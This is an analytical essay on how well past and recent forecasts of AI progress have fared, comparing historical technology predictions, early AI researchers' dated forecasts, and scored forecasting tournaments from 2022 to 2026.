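The first of eight features to compare is the cause of the error. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* cites Arthur C. Clarke, who divided failed predictions into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply, while in a failure of imagination, a vital fact is still undiscovered. Newcomb's mistake was closer to a failure of nerve, because Langley's models had already flown. Rutherford's was a failure of imagination.

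A critic who accuses today's AI sceptics of a failure of nerve should be able to name the facts they are ignoring. Nobody can name the facts behind a failure of imagination, because they have not yet been discovered, and they could just as well be obstacles to AGI as short cuts.

The resemblance also depends on the kind of event being forecast. A first demonstration can happen long before a technology is cheap and common, and old forecasts about one are weak evidence about the other. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour, so a fusion power station is a closer comparison than Fermi's first reactor. Kokotajlo's definition has no such cost limit, which makes the early flights and the first reactor better comparisons for it.

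The target also has to be clear enough for people to agree on when it has been reached. Fermi's reactor met this condition because instruments showed when it sustained a chain reaction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) argues that AI is harder to model than other technologies, partly because it consists of many subfields, several of which could transform the economy on their own. People may therefore disagree about when AGI has arrived.

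Birds proved that flight was possible, and people often point out that human brains prove the same of general intelligence. This is a good reply to a forecast of "never", but a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. People had watched birds fly for all of human history before the first powered aeroplane flew in 1903. The sun shows that fusion works, but it holds its fuel together with its own gravity, which no power station can copy.

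Measured trends can make a surprise less likely. Chanute could point to engines getting lighter, but Rutherford had no comparable trend to suggest that fission was coming. The last three features are how close the speaker was to the work, which affects what they could know; what they stood to gain, which affects what they would say in public; and how much money and effort people were putting in, which affects how quickly the facts could change.

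| Feature | Powered flight | Chain reaction | Fusion power | Early AI | AGI now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the error | Newcomb overlooked recent experiments and other designs | Rutherford didn't know about fission | Bhabha took the fission reactor as a guide | Disputed | Unknown until AGI arrives or clearly stalls |
| Kind of event | First practical machine | First demonstration | Useful electricity | First demonstration | Either, depending on the definition |
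| Clarity of target | Fair; people disagreed about "practicable" | High | High for electricity, lower for break-even | Low | Low to fair |
| Existence proof in nature | Birds | None known at the time | The sun, by means no machine can copy | Human brains | Human brains |
| Measurable trends | Lighter engines | None that pointed to fission | Few in 1955 | Few | Several, but nobody knows what level is enough |
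| Speaker's closeness | Newcomb far, Wright very close | Rutherford and Fermi very close | Bhabha fairly close, Cockcroft very close | Very close | Anything from economists to company leaders |
| Incentives | Few obvious ones | Perhaps a wish to hide a danger | Support for large programmes | Support for a new field | Investors to persuade, or fear of starting a race |
| Scale of investment | Small | Small until the war, then vast | Large, over decades | Small | Vast |

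Early AI resembles today's AI in several ways, but why the early forecasts were wrong matters most. If the first researchers were too optimistic mainly because their computers were far too weak, decades of cheaper computing have removed much of the cause, and their failure is a poor reason to doubt today's forecasts. But if they were too optimistic because success on narrow problems is a bad guide to general intelligence, people impressed by AI's progress in programming could be making the same mistake.

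### Aviation as an argument for both sides

The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI with aviation to explain why he thinks human-level AI is very distant. He says that in surveys he usually names a date ten or twenty times further away than the next most pessimistic person does. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written 117 years after the Wrights' first flights, he compares AI from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders. He compares deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, to the arrival of an engine light enough for flight.

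Brooks expects AI to change the world as much as aeroplanes did, but he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. No amount of work on wings and propellers would have taken anybody there, because rockets work on different principles. He thinks human-level AI would need a similarly new invention, and doesn't think a hundred years of improving the present approach would be enough.

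Brooks adds that we don't know how strong the gravity is. A planet twice as wide as Earth and equally dense would have twice the surface gravity, and a rocket would need about twice the speed to reach orbit. Doubling the speed squares the ratio of a rocket's fueled weight to its empty weight, so a ratio of 10 to 1 becomes 100 to 1. Chemical rockets might not be enough on such a planet. Two hundred years ago nobody could have shown whether they were enough on Earth, and Brooks thinks we are just as ignorant about AI.

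Brooks openly says that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy that fitted them. The analogy explains his view well, but it isn't separate evidence for it. The date it gives depends on his choice to match human-level AI to the Moon landing. He dated the breakthrough in deep learning to about a decade before he wrote, or roughly 2010. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic came sixteen years after the Wrights flew, so if human-level AI is more like crossing the Atlantic, the same history gives a date of about 2026.

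Even a comparison with the Moon landing gives a date too early to fit Brooks's view. People landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years after the first powered flight, and the same interval would put human-level AI at around 2076. That is less than sixty years after Brooks was writing, and he was uneasy even about forecasts of seven decades. People also began developing rockets before aeroplanes had reached their limits. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, and Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. Similarly, if AI does need a new invention, someone may already be working on it.

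By Bartha's standard, Brooks has a clear connection in the aviation case, because wings and propellers need air and there is none on the way to the Moon. He doesn't identify an equivalent barrier in AI. There may be one, but he would have to argue for it from what is known about deep learning and the mind, not from aviation. Not knowing how strong the gravity is supports a wide range of dates rather than a late one, because it could turn out to be weak.

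A reader of Brooks's post also reasonably objected that many useful partial achievements lie between today's AI and human-level AI, and each may teach researchers something about the rest, whereas the space between the Earth and the Moon is mostly empty. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry, where people believed that living matter needed a special vital force until chemists learned to make more and more of its components. Deep learning's record since then fits this comparison fairly well, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Brooks could reply that aeroplanes also kept getting better without getting any closer to the Moon. To settle the question, someone would have to show which human abilities, if any, stay out of reach as AI systems improve.

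Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same history, about what Wilbur Wright could foresee in 1901, two years before the first flight, rather than how far aeroplanes could eventually go. His analogy works best if AGI depends on a last step whose difficulty nobody can judge in advance, as control in the air was for the Wrights. If AGI comes from steady, expensive improvement that outsiders can measure, much of what made the aeroplane hard to foresee is missing, although companies could still make AGI hard to foresee by keeping their best systems private.

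The two arguments are compatible, because AGI could need an invention as different from deep learning as a rocket is from an aeroplane, and experts could still fail to see it coming. Experts also wrongly called spaceflight impossible, so even someone who accepts that human-level AI is "on the Moon" has little reason to be sure it is a hundred years away.

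## AI researchers' own predictions from the 1950s to 2012

Many old forecasts were about AI itself, so learning from them doesn't require an analogy with aeroplanes or reactors. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, and reports 19 known surveys. The best-known failed forecasts all put its arrival too early.

Failed forecasts of AGI's arrival have all been too early, but this pattern is less informative than it looks because AGI doesn't exist yet. A 1965 forecast that AGI would arrive by 1985 has already failed, while a forecast of 2200 can't be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. We would therefore see the same pattern even if most AI researchers had been far too pessimistic. We also need to know how many researchers predicted early dates and how many didn't.

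### What Simon, Good and Minsky forecast

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs. In a 1957 talk they wrote together, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon added that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date. He also warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

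The chess prediction took forty years instead of ten to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The predictions about theorems and music are harder to score, because people can disagree about which theorems are important and which music has value.

In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is defensible if the question is whether computers would ever do these things, but Simon had predicted they would do them "within ten years".

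I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, forecast machines that would outdo people at every intellectual task. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts, shows how Good's dates changed. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. His estimate assumed that it would be built within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

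In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted that in 1978 machines would start designing better machines and science would advance explosively. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten, based on the number of neurons in the brain. He called the date a guess, gave no similar reasoning for it, and said his expectations might be wrong. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that a machine far surpassing any human intellect would exist by 2000. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good was wrong each time, but he stated his uncertainty and changed his dates, as today's forecasters do.

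Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, was more confident. In 1961 he said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime", but by 1967 he was "convinced" that "within a generation" few parts of human intellect would remain beyond machines. If a generation is about thirty years, that means the late 1990s. This is the clearest failure of the group because a leading expert put a confident forecast about AI as a whole in his own book.

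| Forecast | Date named | How firmly | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | "Willing to make" the prediction | About thirty years too early |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Stated as fact | False |
| Good, 1962: machines that transform science and design their successors | 1978 | A guess | False |
| Good, 1970: a machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 | An estimate with a range | False |
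| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | "May" | Not by his death in 2016 |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI substantially solved | "Within a generation" | "Convinced" | False if a generation is thirty years |

### Two quotations in context

The most quoted early AI forecast is probably not genuine. In *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years".

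According to histories of AI that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. He later said that Darrach had made it up. Errors elsewhere in Darrach (1970) give good reason to believe Minsky. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes following a robot called "Shaky" as it rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour. The real robot, Shakey, could barely manage straight corridors, and Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computer systems at the time.

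But Minsky's account of what he did believe is doubtful too. He said in the 1990s that he had agreed with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, that an intelligent machine might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. McCarthy was giving a similar range by 1972, but such a wide range doesn't fit well with Minsky's use of the word "convinced" in his 1967 book.

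People usually quote Simon's 1960 forecast without the sentences around it. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but then listed work that people would keep, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face. Muehlhauser thinks this list makes it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI.

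Simon's list does not make his forecast correct, because the list was about *comparative* advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still spend her time operating and leave the typing to him. In the same way, people might keep driving diggers even if machines could do it, because the machines would be more useful elsewhere. So Simon wrongly predicted that machines would be technically able to do all human work by 1980, though he did not predict that people would have no work.

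### The sceptics and the 1972 survey

Some contemporaries of Simon, Good and Minsky were more sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At an event in 1961, he had suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a job that anyone could describe, which is a fair description of today's neural networks. At the same event, McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

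Most early AI papers gave no date. Muehlhauser notes that sceptical researchers may have had less reason than optimists to publish their expectations, so counting published forecasts could make the field look more optimistic than it was.

A survey reduces this problem because every respondent answers the same question. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50 years.

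The first group was wrong, since nothing of the kind existed in 1992. The second group's deadline has also passed, because fifty years from the survey was 2022. The other 42% have been right so far, but lists of successful forecasts don't include them.

How badly the second group did depends on when AGI arrives. The poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some of these people may have had 35 years in mind, while others meant 50. Mullins's rule for scoring old forecasts allows a 50-year forecast to be off by 15 years, so a forecast of 2022 would count as a success if AGI arrived by 2037. If AGI arrives in 2050, the LEAP experts' median year, the forecast will have been 28 years too early.

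Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer in the 1972 survey, fifty years, was further off than in almost all later surveys, which typically gave thirty to forty. The survey question had 63 respondents, while the dataset of public predictions she compared it with had only eleven other predictions from before 1980. If the two sources disagree about what AI researchers thought, the famous optimists are more likely to be unrepresentative. However, researchers had seen fifteen years of slow progress by 1972, so the survey can't show what they would have said in 1960.

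The poll did not ask respondents how confident they were, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the published account gives few details of its method. Michie wrote that an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress was "lacking at present".

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old AI forecasts. It starts with 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when AI would match human thinking.

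Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one date. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year itself if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance. For a survey, he used the median answer, so a poll of dozens of people had the same weight as one person's remark. According to Grace, the 1972 survey appears in the data twice by accident.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which contradicts the joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The joke that AI is always about twenty years away had some support, because 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. A forecaster who chooses that distance can make the work sound relevant with little risk of being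 proved wrong before retirement.

They also concluded that experts' forecasts looked almost the same as non-experts', and that both looked like the 15 forecasts that had already failed. These two conclusions damaged experts' reputation much more than the earlier ones. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) again judged experts' AI timelines unreliable in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

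Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake, as they acknowledge. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public spreadsheet has no column identifying the experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument. Five people, including Good and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups, and one of the "expert" entries was Darrach, the *Life* journalist.

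Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups based on what people worked on.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with people who chose to work on AGI the most optimistic and people outside the field the least. This removes the evidence that experts and outsiders make the same forecasts. It doesn't show that the experts knew more, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

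The resemblance to past failures is also misleading. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that failed forecasts are bound to be unusually short, since long ones haven't had time to fail. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year forecasts would make up half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts. If the failures look just like the whole set, forecasters must have changed their habits over time, so the comparison can't show that recent forecasters are repeating old mistakes.

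AI Impacts compared forecasts made before and after 2000 and found that both groups placed AGI about equally far in the future, with any difference small enough that it could easily be chance. This could mean that forecasters ignore what is happening in AI and simply name a date comfortably far away. But the pattern could also be reasonable, as it would be if AGI's chance of arriving stayed the same each year.

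The wide disagreement that Armstrong and Sotala found remains after the corrections. Gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were common, so many of those dates must be badly wrong. This is a reason to distrust any one expert's date, though, as AI Impacts notes, it doesn't make the whole spread of forecasts uninformative.

### Whose forecasts are in the data

AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and forecasts that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing forecasts, which left 65. Muehlhauser found that 46 of them, about 70%, came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

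MIRI contractors collected the forecasts. Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, belonged to the group of futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found a rather different set of forecasts. While reading for his study, he found several suitable forecasts that were not in the data.

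Public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compared the two for similar groups of people and found that survey dates were roughly a decade later, though about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. People with exciting views probably speak up more often.

The same page supports the belief that the first forecasters were unusually optimistic. All six forecasts made before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so one time in 64. But that calculation assumes the forecasts were independent, and the pioneers knew one another well. Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. Because the early optimism comes from a handful of people who influenced one another, it is closer to one failure than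 to six.

### Why the early forecasts were wrong

One cause of the failed predictions was treating chess as a test of general intelligence. Claude Shannon's *Programming a computer for playing chess*, first presented in 1949, notes that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, some early researchers went further and believed that understanding great chess would mean finding the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat the world champion without being able to do anything else.

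Researchers also misjudged which tasks were hard. Michie wrote that finding our way around and handling objects feel easy because everyone has practised these skills for most of their waking life and is a "Grandmaster" at them. He said a computer could guide a spacecraft to the Moon and back with fairly simple equations, but that going to the tobacconist's and back was much harder, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked, and nobody could program a response to everything in advance.

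Researchers also had no good measure of progress. Early programs solved small, tidy problems, and researchers took this as a sign that programs would go on to solve larger ones. But the number of possibilities a program had to search grew explosively with the size of the problem. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that when he visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory in 1974, general intelligence seemed like it might be close, but that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

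Their computers were also extremely weak. In 1961, Minsky thought it possible but unlikely that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. If human-level AI needs anything like the computing power of today's largest systems, researchers could not have built it on Minsky's schedule, however clever they were.

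Lack of computing power is the cause that has most clearly gone away. Progress is also easier to measure now. The mistake about chess could recur with programming or mathematics, but it would be a smaller mistake because a single modern model can write programs, translate and prove theorems, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Michie's point about everyday skills matters more for forecasts that include physical work, such as those in the AI Impacts surveys, than for LEAP's definition of AGI.

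Another possible cause of error, which is harder to rule out, is that AI may require new ideas whose arrival is hard to predict. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs only money and hard work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can forecast grind fairly well, but not insight. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, whose age suggested to them that a proof probably wasn't close. They would trust a forecast that AI will follow from faster computers only if the forecaster showed that no new insight was needed, which many forecasters in their data didn't do. People who now expect larger models to lead to AGI have to show the same thing. Those who think an insight is missing and will take decades have no better way of dating it.

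### Caution after 1973

For a long period, few AI researchers promised human-level AI, contrary to the claim that they have been doing so for seventy years. Muehlhauser concludes that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that most researchers then realised how hard the problem was. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler et al., 1973) already described machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

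The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems" rather than human-level AI. Companies bought these programs to copy a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One of them saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders. The collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three came from extrapolating computing power, not from excitement about expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, when senior figures warned their colleagues that expectations were too high.

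If AI researchers learned from the field's first failures, the forecasts of the 1960s are weaker evidence about today's experts. Anyone who cites Minsky's forecasts to doubt a researcher who now expects AGI soon has to explain why the lesson of the 1970s didn't last. It may not have lasted, because many of today's researchers joined the field long after the last AI winter.

Researchers may also have been cautious for reasons other than better judgement. In June 1972, Michie and nine others met in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence, and said it was too early to speculate about how their research would affect society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this claim was disingenuous and partly a response to threats to their funding. The argument is about social effects, not dates, but researchers worried about funding could have had similar reasons to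 avoid bold forecasts.

The later caution also does not show that AI researchers had become good forecasters. They published few dated predictions that can be checked, and someone embarrassed by predicting progress too early may overcorrect and expect it too late.

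## How recent forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since 2022, researchers have asked large groups of people for the probabilities of specific developments in AI, with rules for judging the outcomes, some of which are now known. These forecasts are much easier to score than Simon's or Minsky's, and researchers wrote most of the questions before anyone knew who would be right. The forecasts' main weakness is that nearly all extend only a few years ahead.

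### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

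Three of the questions about AI concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. A fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

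| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the superforecasters' Brier score on these four outcomes is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

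Fermi's single miss at 10% was weak evidence of poor calibration, but four misses are stronger evidence. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' about a 1 in 500 chance. The outcomes weren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models and similar systems improved, so this is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. But however closely the outcomes were linked, the superforecasters' probabilities imply at most a 2.3% chance that all four would happen.

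The Olympiad result also has a selection effect. The question was what year AI would win the medal, so it could be resolved by mid-2025 only if the medal came early. If AI had still been failing at the Olympiad, the question would have stayed open and nobody would have counted it as a success for the sceptics. Old AGI forecasts have the opposite problem, because only the ones that were too early have had time to fail.

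Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology, in the same tournament and using the same methods, so a general bias against new technology can't explain both errors.

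Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The group's median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The older studies also found trends more reliable than opinion.

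### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The forecasters in another exercise were much more enthusiastic about AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the 421 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the combined forecast of AI researchers in 2023 was 2047.

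| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
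| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look almost perfect, though the FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

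Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to good calibration. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue did, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

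Forecasters also underestimated at least one danger. OpenAI raised its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or similar weapons. The median forecaster had given this a 30% chance.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher at METR, predicted in everyday terms what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she named an easier task that she gave AI an 80% chance of managing and a harder one that she gave it a 20% chance. She scored these predictions in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

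Three of the five easier tasks were done or probably done by then. AI models had finished a Pokémon game, could probably make a simple story game, and had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got full marks. They were close to making a coherent four-minute film, and she couldn't tell whether an AI had organised a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper looked done "in spirit", because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though it was still poor at explaining its results. No AI was anywhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

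Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected, but her probabilities still look reasonable. They implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would happen by December. By August, three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones had happened. Cotra judged her own forecasts, with help from two AI models, and she notes that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

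### What the expert panel expected

The LEAP panel's short-range forecasts about software have been too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

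A reader pointed out that this test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance over what AI could already do was smaller than the jump in the best score from one to five suggests. The panel's forecast was still much too low, but a test this small can exaggerate the advance made by one good model.

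The panel also forecast METR's estimate of how long a software task can be before an AI model's success rate falls below a certain level, such as 80%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best result at 80% was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The rise from 1.5 hours was more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

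METR's figures are very uncertain for the best models, because few of its tasks are too hard for them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had recently doubled its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

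On the same measure, people who expected faster progress erred in the opposite direction. The forum user tdko (2025) read one of the curves behind *AI 2027* as implying a task length of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model, which had just set the record at 50% success, managed 27 minutes at 80%, about a ninth of the forecast. Even Mythos, in May 2026, had not reached four hours at 80% success.

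Another of the panel's questions shows that people can disagree about whether a forecast has come true. In a survey published in February 2026, the panel asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the published summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI probably already matches superforecasters on the test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but professional forecasters also beat AI systems in a tournament that Metaculus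 held in spring 2026.

### A Millennium Prize problem

The panel's largest surprise so far was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

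A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge chose the general approach, but he said that Claude went well beyond him near the end.

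The panel's question is still formally open. In Reynolds's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, and Mayland gave that only a 2% chance. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

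So the 10% for 2027 will probably count as a good forecast, even though AI had solved two of the problems by then. The 20% for 2030 is more informative. For forecasters who knew about the two-year wait, it was roughly an estimate of the chance that a solution would be published by the end of 2028. Mayland, who knew about it, gave 40%. Understanding AI has already restated the question loosely, presenting the 10% as the superforecasters' estimate that someone would solve a problem by the end of 2026.

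Other forecasts were further off. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that forecasters were still saying 2035 a week before the proof. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating was shocked in October when an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, which he had never expected to see proved in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight that probably wasn't close, and the proof came fourteen years later.

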